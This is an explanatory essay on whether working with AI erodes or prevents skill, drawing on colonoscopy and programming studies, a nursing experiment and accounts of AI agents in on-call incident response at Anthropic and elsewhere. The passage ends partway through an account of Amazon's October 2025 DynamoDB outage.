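Most of the pilot studies compared people who already differed, and none measured the same airline crews before and after navigation computers arrived. Researchers studying AI have come closer to doing that. In Poland, they compared what the same group of doctors found without AI before and after their clinics began using it. In the United States, two researchers working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly assigned programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The Polish study is evidence about skill fade because the doctors had learned the skill long before, while the programming trial is evidence about never-skilling because everyone in it was learning something new.

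### Before and after AI in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

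Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial already under way at four clinics. Each clinic installed an AI tool in late 2021, which then switched on or off depending on the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

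The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and warning symptoms. In remarks published in The Hospitalist, the researchers said they had expected a small effect and assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected.

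After AI arrived, the doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. They may have missed only the less serious growths, but these numbers are too small to show that.

### Did AI cause the fall?

The study was observational, and the clinics' workload changed around the time they introduced AI. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that busier doctors may have hurried, but they had no data on inspection times, which would have helped show whether this happened.

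Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The analysis adjusted for both differences. But the records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and patients from a waiting list may differ from others in ways that age and sex don't capture.

With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations in the later period, which is better than they managed without AI in the same months but no better than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the doctors had lost skill and that AI made up only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. But the pattern would be the same if the patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas, and the study's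 data fit both explanations.

The fall was uneven too. The rate for the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues noted could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drop when measured again. Still, the rate fell at all four clinics, and only four endoscopists improved.

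If AI did cause the fall, a change in attention seems a more likely main reason than lack of practice. The doctors still did almost as many diagnostic examinations without AI as before, and nothing in the retention research suggests that someone with 28 years' experience forgets what an adenoma looks like in three months. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov took this to mean that doctors wait for the tool's marks instead of searching for themselves. If that habit carries over to days without AI, doctors could miss growths that they would recognise if they looked straight at them.

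van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) gave a more favourable interpretation in a letter to the journal, published under the same title as the study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argued, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They called this "skill reallocation", and thought it became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the tool switched off.

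In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that is harder to spot and was not counted in the study.

### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

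| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group was reliably better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues had expected both groups to find more polyps with AI and to keep that gain without it.

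This is only partly reassuring. AI didn't help the experienced endoscopists, so they may never have come to depend on it. The data are also consistent with a fall in their rate from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists gained about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, which might have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

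The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggested that the fall among the Polish doctors may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that wanted to give up its AI tool. But engineers who work with an AI agent keep the agent and take over only now and then, so their position is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

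Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors maintained their detection rates without AI after their hospital introduced it. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The study doesn't support deskilling, but it doesn't rule it out, because ordinary learning over three years could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The best medical evidence that AI causes skill fade is therefore one study whose results have several other possible explanations, and two later studies did not find the same effect.

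### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and learn new ones throughout their careers. Shen and Tamkin (2026) chose Trio for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Trio is a Python library that lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from another computer. Such programs are hard to follow because several things are in progress at once.

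The researchers recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. All of them wrote Python at least once a week and had never used the Trio library. Everyone had the instructions and web search, and half could also use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Each person had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and one that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could.

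Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered finding errors in code, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. According to Anthropic's published summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance would rarely produce one that large. The assistant saved people about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance.

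The largest gap was on the debugging questions, and the smallest was on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison and reported it only as a chart, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but their explanation is plausible. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the additional errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how it works to fix them. The assistant's code usually ran the first time, so most people who used it missed that practice.

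This is the most relevant part of the trial for on-call engineers, since diagnosing an incident is a kind of debugging. It also fits Bainbridge's point that skill depends on use and feedback.

Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience, although some of the groups were tiny. Even experienced programmers therefore seemed to learn less about something new when they used the assistant. The same could happen to a senior on-call engineer with services that her team has added since the agent arrived, if she has never traced their failures.

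In Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. For the main study, the researchers switched to another crowd-work platform and checked screen recordings. A software team that asks its engineers to diagnose some incidents without AI may well find that some of them use it anyway, particularly at night.

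### Ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
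| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations or worked things out for themselves scored about as well as those without AI. Only the two who questioned the assistant about its finished code did clearly better, and two people are too few to base a policy on. The researchers also didn't assign people to different ways of using the assistant. Curious or capable programmers may ask better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns don't establish what caused the difference in learning.

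The four people who kept handing their errors to the assistant scored lowest and were the slowest. They were active for the whole half hour and asked many questions, but their questions were requests for a fix. Their behavior is the closest to that of an engineer who keeps asking an agent why the service is still failing.

People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it in. Shen and Tamkin took this as a sign that mental effort matters more than time spent typing. If that is right, a team won't preserve much skill by having its engineers type the commands an agent recommends. Asking them to predict each command's result before running it might do more, though Shen and Tamkin did not test that.

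Participants who used AI knew at least partly what they had missed. They rated their learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some wrote that they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the details. Most pilots in Ebbatson's study also suspected that their skills had declined, so people may notice such losses more often than Endsley's evidence on awareness suggests. But it is easier to notice a general loss of skill than to realize during an incident that one has misunderstood it.

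The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it shows only that people learned less in their first session. Someone who used Trio at work for a month might catch up. The trial tested a chat assistant that answered when asked. Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents to harm learning more, because agents need even less from the user. This seems likely, but they did not test it. The result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells AI coding tools.

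### People who keep learning, and people who learn the wrong thing

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked in users' practice records for a pattern they linked to AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also appeared on the team lists for two elite competitions, one for university students and one for schoolchildren. Among people who started in the AI era and reached the university competition, those who had moved further towards the pattern tended to do better in contests without AI.

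The researchers explain the finding as a selection effect, in which the competitions select people who used AI to add to their practice and turn away those who used it to replace practice. The finding therefore shows that some people can use AI heavily and still acquire the skill, and that a test without AI can help identify them. It doesn't show that AI makes experts better. Codeforces does not stop people using AI in its contests, so improvement measured there is less reliable than the results of the elite competitions.

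Tests of other office work have mostly found that gains from AI don't last without it. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which AI improved people's performance on writing tasks such as a welcome email but did not improve the next task they did alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants without technical training who used it for data science lost their new abilities when they no longer had access to it. This is closer to never learning a skill ("never-skilling") than to losing one, and a manager who looks only at the work might not notice it.

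*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling and never-skilling from "mis-skilling", which means acquiring a flawed skill that looks like a real one. It cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. The students' confidence also no longer indicated whether they were right.

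An on-call engineer could be misled in the same way. Suppose that in the invented payments failure, the reporting job had finished by itself just as the agent undid the release. The errors would have stopped, and the engineer would have blamed the release. She might then suspect releases too readily for years, because the feedback seemed to confirm her wrong diagnosis.

### What this leaves unknown about on-call engineers

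Neither the colonoscopy study nor the programming trial measured experienced on-call engineers. The doctors were experienced, but their task was to spot a shape on a screen, which takes seconds and doesn't require reasoning about causes. The programmers' task was closer to on-call work, but they were learning a library in an hour for a flat fee. Nobody in either study had to reject a wrong diagnosis or take over a failing system partway through an incident. The studies therefore don't estimate how much diagnostic skill an engineer with ten years of incident experience would lose in a year of approving an agent's proposals, or how quickly she would recover it.

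Anthropic also studied its own engineers and noted that using an AI system well means supervising it, which takes the same skills that using it may wear away. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to programmers, and it applies directly to on-call work. The study asked engineers about their work, so it can show what they believe is happening to their skills. Measuring any loss would require testing them without the AI, as the Polish clinics unintentionally did on alternate days.

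Such tests are rare partly because the largest datasets on AI use don't record what people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that these datasets contain millions of observations, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Similarly, the records of a company with an AI operations agent will show how fast each incident ended and whether an engineer approved the fix, but not whether that engineer could have found the cause alone. To find out, a team could have engineers diagnose a few old incidents from saved data without AI help, once before adopting the agent and again six months later. It would also need a comparison group, because a change in the team's workload could otherwise confound the result, as it did in Poland.

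## How nurses and Anthropic's on-call engineers handle a wrong AI diagnosis

On-call engineers have to reject an agent's diagnosis when it is wrong, and researchers have tested something close to this in nursing. In June 2025, three researchers at Ohio State University published an experiment on how well people judged patients when an AI tool was right, when it was badly wrong and when they had no tool. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) summarises the results for general readers.

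### Ten patients and a misleading prediction

In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they rated the emergencies high and the other patients low. *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by the nursing association AONL, describes the setting as remote patient monitoring.

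Participants worked in four set-ups: without AI, with an AI-generated percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with a display of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, and with both the prediction and the marks.

When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The article doesn't explain how the researchers turned ratings into percentages, but these can't be changes in the share of cases judged correctly, because a share can't fall by more than 100%. They may be changes in error, in which case the misled ratings were about twice as far off as without AI. Or they may be changes in how much more concern participants showed for the emergencies than for the other patients. In that case, a fall of 100% means participants could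 no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about the wrong patients.

On either reading, the worst predictions did more harm than the best ones did good. If a tool improves people's judgements by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsens them by 108% in the tenth, the average is still an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that tracked only the average would miss the harm in the tenth case. An agent could likewise shorten most of a team's incidents, greatly lengthen a few, and still improve the team's average recovery time.

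The cases that went wrong were not especially hard. On their own, participants easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. But those who saw a misleading prediction consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Follow-up analyses suggested that they couldn't reliably tell a right prediction from a wrong one. Morey and colleagues thought the prediction had changed how participants reasoned about the patient, not that participants were being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI.

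Accepting a wrong AI diagnosis is a different problem from skill fade, because people working without the tool could still judge these cases. A wrong proposal can mislead people whose skills are intact, so a team can't assume that engineers who stay in practice will catch an agent's errors.

J. Paul Reed, who manages incidents at the financial company Chime, showed a graph from the nursing experiment in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk at the QCon San Francisco software conference. He concluded that people do best when the AI offers only an explanation, without an answer. Morey and colleagues were more cautious, reporting that the marks alone had a similar effect to the predictions, but a weaker one. This suggests that the marks helped less when the AI was right and did less harm when it was wrong. Adding marks to the predictions made no significant difference.

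The marks highlighted certain vital signs, and the nurse drew the conclusion. An AI operations agent usually argues for its own diagnosis, so an engineer who reads its explanation is in much the same position as a participant who saw both the prediction and the marks.

Only twelve of the participants were licensed, so the experiment can't show much about whether experience protects people from an AI's mistakes. Morey and colleagues wrote that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from them. An account from Anthropic suggests that having seen the same failure before does help.

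### What Claude found on New Year's Eve

Alex Palcuie is on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running, and he previously did similar work at Google. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a QCon London talk published in August 2026, he said that since January he had been asking Claude about problems before opening his monitoring dashboards. People often ask him whether Claude now fixes Anthropic's incidents. He said it doesn't, noting that his team is still hiring. His answer is more credible because it doesn't help Anthropic's marketing, but it is one engineer's account and includes no figures on how often Claude is right.

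Palcuie divided incident response into the four stages of a loop that a US Air Force colonel devised to explain why some fighter pilots kept winning. The pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. Palcuie rated Claude as superhuman at observing, because it can query many sources at once and doesn't get bored by thousands of lines of logs. He would not trust it to orient, which means working out what the observations mean.

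Palcuie's best example of observing comes from New Year's Eve, when few staff were working and errors began to rise on one of Anthropic's models. He asked Claude to investigate. He had written it a guide to how a request travels through Anthropic's servers, and it had a company file describing the main data tables. Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images.

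Many engineers would have stopped there, but the code had been running for weeks, so Claude examined the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started that night. Claude then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same email address pattern. The other 3,800 had never sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that the errors were a side effect.

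Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug to another team. He would not have woken the people who deal with account abuse on New Year's Eve. Claude suggested a hypothesis he didn't have, and he could judge it easily once he saw it, because 200 strangers don't all send 22 images on the same evening by chance.

In another incident, programs on Anthropic's servers were crashing. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had not yet trained for on-call work gave Claude the logs. Claude found the file and line of the failing check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages. Palcuie thought newcomers might even have an advantage, because they have no habit of reading logs by hand.

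### A lost cache that looked like a busy night

Claude's repeated mistake concerns the system that runs Claude itself. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. To avoid recomputing everything for every new token, the servers compute two lists of numbers for each token, its key and its value, which don't change afterwards, and save them in a key-value cache. They do the heavy work once, when they process the whole prompt, a stage engineers call prefill. After that, they read from the cache and compute only the newest token.

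According to Palcuie, the cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When the servers lose it, they have to repeat the prefill stage for prompts they have already processed, and this large amount of unplanned computing leads to errors. On his graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together.

Whenever Palcuie asked Claude to explain a graph like this, it answered that request volume had gone up and that Anthropic needed more servers. The servers were overloaded, and the errors did begin when requests rose, but the lost cache had created the extra work. Claude had mistaken an effect for the cause. More servers might absorb some of that work, but they wouldn't restore the cache, and an engineer who added them might never ask why it was lost.

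Palcuie said he had corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He said he could add a note to Claude's file of standing instructions and Claude would understand this particular case, but it would still confuse correlation with causation in the other 99 situations.

He thought a new member of the team would accept the capacity diagnosis at once. Online services do run out of capacity, and the graph looks just as it would if this one had. Adding servers also sounds harmless. A newcomer who carefully checks the proposal against the graph will find that they agree, because the graph shows nothing about the cache. The newcomer may also have seen Claude solve the crashing programs in seconds the week before. During the incident, the two answers would look alike, since both arrive quickly and with evidence.

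Palcuie reads the graph no better than the newcomer does, but he knows that a service can create its own extra load when it loses its cache of saved work. He has seen this outage so often in the past year that he can't ignore the possibility. An engineer with two explanations in mind can look for an observation that distinguishes them. The count of requests arriving from outside should have risen if customers were sending more, but stayed about level if the servers had lost the cache and were repeating old work.

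A runbook could record the fact about the cache, but it would be much harder to write down the habit of remembering it when engineers see that graph. They get that habit by being wrong about the graph or watching someone else be wrong.

### Palcuie's learning problem

Palcuie said he had not resolved what he calls the learning problem, which is what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests undoing a release, the engineer approves, and the fix works. He thinks senior responders are skilled because they have learned from past failures and from watching others debug the system, not because they are cleverer than other people. He fears that if AI takes over that work, engineers will lose the feedback that shows them what each action does to the system.

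He worries that juniors will no longer get practice from easier incidents, such as rolling back a release while everyone waits or searching the history to decide whether to. They may then misjudge how to respond when the model can't resolve a serious failure. This is never-skilling, in the terms used for the programming trial.

His concern about senior engineers is partly that they could lose the motive to fix recurring faults. Companies have tended to put a small team on call for an important system, instead of having 50 or 100 senior engineers each take a turn once a year. Members of a small team are woken repeatedly by the same faults, so they spend their working hours removing them. If an agent handles the alert at night, nobody is bothered enough to insist on a permanent fix. Software engineers can usually change the system that wakes them, but Bainbridge's operators didn't design their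 plant and so had no comparable incentive to lose.

Palcuie also wants agents to succeed at on-call work, which he described as a tax on people's sleep and relationships. He hopes that agents will handle the standard mitigations so that engineers can prevent whole classes of failure. But juniors learn from those standard incidents, and he did not explain how juniors would learn if agents handled them. He presented no measurements of his colleagues' skills, so his account is evidence of an experienced engineer's concern but doesn't show that skills have declined.

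AI is also taking over incident reviews, which could make up for some of the lost practice. Palcuie used to ask a junior engineer with a minor part in an incident to write the review, to teach them how the pieces fitted together. Claude now drafts the review from the chat log and meeting transcript. He said the drafts are readable and about 80% right, but they tend to jump to a single cause and leave out history that nobody wrote down, such as why the team never tested its backup database. His team tells Claude to leave a marker wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat the review as official until people have resolved every marker.

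Reed was harsher, arguing that a good review finds what nobody had noticed, while a summary only covers what is on record. He has known an incident to happen because somebody came back from holiday, which no AI would think to ask about. He told the audience that a company should stop doing reviews if it only has AI summarise its incidents and then files the summaries away. An engineer who resolves Claude's markers probably learns more than one who reads a finished summary, but less than one who has to build the explanation from scratch.

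### A team that could not read its own fix

Reed's talk also included an incident in which the engineers could hardly check the AI's work. He collected his stories from a network of people who study incidents, so he may not have worked on this one himself. A company was running two versions of the same service, one written in Java and the other in Go, while it moved from one to the other. The Go version didn't handle an unusual case that the Java version did, so it left some data without the labels that other programs needed.

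The team asked an AI to copy the missing part from Java into Go. Reed would have expected this to go well, because the task was small and the AI had working code to copy. The team deployed the result, and it caused a second incident. They had forgotten to ask for unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should, so the code came without them. The responders also had trouble reviewing the code, because the service's original author had left long before and they knew very little Go, which was why they were using AI.

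The team had to release the service two or three times, and the clean-up took days. Reed estimated that the AI-written code made the incident two to three times longer, but acknowledged that he couldn't prove what would have happened without it. He believes the person coordinating the response would have brought in somebody who knew Go if they had known that the team was using AI. He therefore asked engineers to tell the coordinator whenever they use AI in an incident and what they are using it for.

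This team may never have had the skill in question, so we can learn little about skill fade from the incident. It does show how AI lets people do work they can't check. Before AI, engineers who didn't know Go would have had to find someone who did, and that person could also have reviewed the fix. The team did have a working Java version, though, and could have run the same data through both versions and compared the results, which takes some care but no knowledge of Go.

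### How diagnostic agents go wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the mistakes that six openly available models made in 48,000 simulated diagnoses of faults in two test systems. In each run, the model received a set of alerts and either a map of how the system's components depended on one another or tools for exploring it. Each run had only one fault to find, which made it much simpler than a real incident.

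The models did badly. Each could offer three guesses, and even the best model's guesses included the right component and type of fault in at most 36% of cases for one system and 9% for the other. These were small or medium-sized models that a company could run on its own machines, so the results don't show how well the commercial models behind most current agents would do.

The types of mistake may carry over better. The researchers defined 16 reasoning failures and had another model, GPT-5, look for them in about 3,000 of the transcripts. Some were linked to wrong answers much more strongly than others, including fixing on one explanation too early and failing to drop a belief after contrary evidence appeared. When a transcript showed either of these, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right. People make both mistakes too, and an engineer and an agent together may do worse than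 either alone, because the engineer can anchor on a cause that the agent settled on too early.

Riddell and colleagues also found that the model sometimes blames the component that shows a symptom instead of the one that caused it, a mistake they call confused provenance. Claude seems to have made a similar mistake with the lost cache, since it saw overloaded servers and proposed fixing them. In the researchers' data, this mistake didn't predict wrong answers, probably because they counted a run as correct if any of its three guesses was right.

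The models often did better when the researchers withheld traces, which record the calls between services. When given traces, the models focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. An engineer might also overlook such connections when a proposed diagnosis presents a neat chain of calls.

### What engineers trust and what they question

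Commercial models can do much better. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and connected it to the monitoring data of a test system at an anonymous company. The agent had read-only access, and it posted its diagnosis and suggested fixes in the chat channel where the engineers already handled incidents. The researchers deliberately caused ten failures. Three of them set off the same alert for different reasons, and the agent told them apart. It named the right cause in all ten, though two of the diagnoses were scored as only partly correct in the final scoring.

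The agent's proposed fixes were weaker. In one case, it proposed a command that looked for a missing program file in Amazon's storage, although the file came from a different supplier. In another, it told the engineer to check a connection to a password store that appeared nowhere in its evidence. Two raters scored the output, and a practising on-call engineer then settled their disagreements and lowered four passing scores on which both raters had agreed. The raters, who had less operational experience, had judged some of the faulty output to be correct.

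Senja and colleagues then showed examples to six engineers at the company. All six used the agent's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six questioned its recommended fixes. One said that without the fixes, "I would fully trust it". Being more careful with fixes makes sense if the aim is to avoid breaking something, since a wrong command can do damage by itself. A wrong diagnosis can also do damage by leading the engineer to look in the wrong place, but the ten staged failures gave the engineers little reason to worry about that.

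One of them had already encountered an incomplete diagnosis in a real incident. The agent correctly found that a job had failed because the system couldn't fetch a program file. An automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted the file, but the agent had no access to that account. Its message didn't indicate that the diagnosis was incomplete, and an engineer who checked it would have confirmed every statement without learning why the file was missing.

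The agent's confidence label wouldn't have helped much either. It reflected how many of the agent's data requests had succeeded and how much background material it had found, so an agent that misinterprets everything it retrieves can still receive the top label. The engineers disagreed about whether the label was useful, and one feared that a confident label early in an incident would lead the whole team in the wrong direction.

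The agent helped engineers most on systems they didn't know well. They thought it would save 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system, compared with two to five on routine problems. An engineer who had joined three months earlier said it gave them enough background to take the next step on a system that was entirely new to them. Engineers in that position have the most reason to use the agent, but they are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

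*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.4 that explained two real failures from nightly product tests at Westermo, a Swedish company that makes network equipment. Six practitioners at the company reviewed the agent's reports and discussed them for about 80 minutes. They warned that a plausible wrong conclusion keeps influencing people even after they have put the report aside. If the agent describes something as normal, one said, "then you might not even think about looking there."

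They still valued the section that listed evidence, even when they rejected the stated cause, because it led them to the relevant logs. Jansson and colleagues concluded that such agents may be more useful for finding evidence than for giving a definitive diagnosis. Palcuie came to a similar conclusion about Claude.

The Westermo study is small and concerns test failures, which don't need urgent fixes overnight. The researchers had no independent record of the true causes, so the practitioners were judging which answers seemed right. The researchers also ran each set-up 30 times on each failure to see how consistent its conclusions were, and noted that an agent can be consistently wrong. An engineer who doubts a proposal and asks the agent again may therefore get the same wrong answer.

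### Checking a proposal and thinking of another one

These cases call on two abilities. An engineer can check the agent's proposal against the evidence by opening the logs it cites, confirming that they contain what the agent claims, and comparing the times. She can also think of other causes that could have produced the same evidence.

Checking the AI's claims would have exposed the command that looked in the wrong storage and the advice about a password store that nothing in the evidence mentioned. It would not have exposed the capacity diagnosis, because requests really had doubled when the errors began. Nor would it have exposed the diagnosis in the invented payments failure, where the release really had started a few minutes before the errors. Evidence supports a diagnosis only if it fits the alternatives less well, so an engineer who can't think of an alternative may check every line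 and end up more confident in a wrong answer.

Loss of practice probably threatens an engineer's ability to think of rival diagnoses more than her ability to check the agent's. She gets some practice at checking as long as she reads the agent's proposals properly, but almost none at forming a hypothesis from a bare alert, because the agent has always done it before she opens the laptop. Checking also relies less on recall, because the evidence is in the proposal and she only has to recognise that something doesn't match. She has to recall a rival diagnosis unprompted, and Bainbridge expected recall to suffer from disuse.

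The 747 pilots who never looked at the working instruments fit this account fairly well. Comparing two dials is easy, but they may not have suspected that the dial in front of them was wrong, or they may just have been slow to look.

Approval fatigue may well lead engineers to stop checking the AI's proposals before they lose any knowledge. But that is a lapse of attention, and a bad experience with one wrong proposal might correct it. Paying closer attention won't teach an engineer what a lost cache looks like if they have forgotten or never knew.

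Engineers can also often test a proposal by carrying it out. Palcuie advises them to undo a release if that is easy and see whether the errors fall. In the payments failure, this would have shown within a few minutes that the release wasn't the cause. The engineer wouldn't have needed a rival hypothesis to find that out, though she would have needed one immediately afterwards. The method works only for actions that are quick and reversible and give a clear result. Adding servers after a lost cache, for example, might reduce the errors somewhat and so seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis.

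A more serious objection is that agents can generate rival hypotheses themselves, as Claude did on New Year's Eve. Riddell and colleagues recommend making models consider several hypotheses early. A team could require its agent to list three possible causes, each with an observation that would rule it out, and the engineer would only have to recognise the right one. This seems worth doing, but an agent's list will tend to have the same gaps as its first answer. Claude gave the same wrong explanation of the same kind of graph until Palcuie corrected it, and the agent at the anonymous company could not have suspected a clean-up rule in an account it had no access to. The engineer's own hypotheses matter most in incidents where the agent lacks the necessary data or experience.

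In the nursing experiment, people who could have judged the patients correctly on their own still followed the prediction, so having the ability is not enough either. An engineer might protect herself by writing down her own guess before she reads the agent's, and then comparing the two. None of the four set-ups in the nursing experiment tested this. It would take time in an urgent incident, and engineers who are tired or under pressure would be tempted to skip it.

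The claim that engineers lose the skill of forming hypotheses faster than the skill of checking them is an inference. A team that tests its engineers on old incidents could check it by showing them two kinds of wrong proposal. Some would cite evidence that doesn't match the logs, and others would cite accurate evidence but name the wrong cause. If the inference is right, engineers who have spent a year approving an agent's proposals will still catch most of the first kind, but will accept more of the second kind than they did before.

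## What Amazon's October 2025 outage asked of its engineers

In most of those cases, people had an AI tool's answer to accept or reject. In a novel failure, engineers may have to find the cause and a way to recover by themselves, and companies seldom publish enough detail to show how their engineers did it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and databases, published that detail after an outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the time of each main step. Craig Howard, an engineer on the database where the failure began, added details in a conference talk. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-made transcript of the talk and may contain errors.

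The automation that failed was conventional software following fixed rules. There is no sign that an AI agent caused the outage, and AI coding tools did not cause it either, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026). The software could not repair the damage, so people had to finish the recovery and were left with the hardest part, as Bainbridge would have expected.

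### An empty address record

Many of AWS's own services and its customers depend on the DynamoDB database. A program that connects to DynamoDB first looks up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. Behind that name are hundreds of load balancers, which share out requests among servers. Their addresses change too often for people to maintain by hand, so AWS divided the job between two programs. The Planner writes plans that set how much traffic each load balancer should get, and the Enactor puts the latest plan into DNS. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that one can fail without stopping the updates.

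That night one copy repeatedly lost its turn to make updates and fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy was then clearing out very old plans, so it deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB's address record for the region empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

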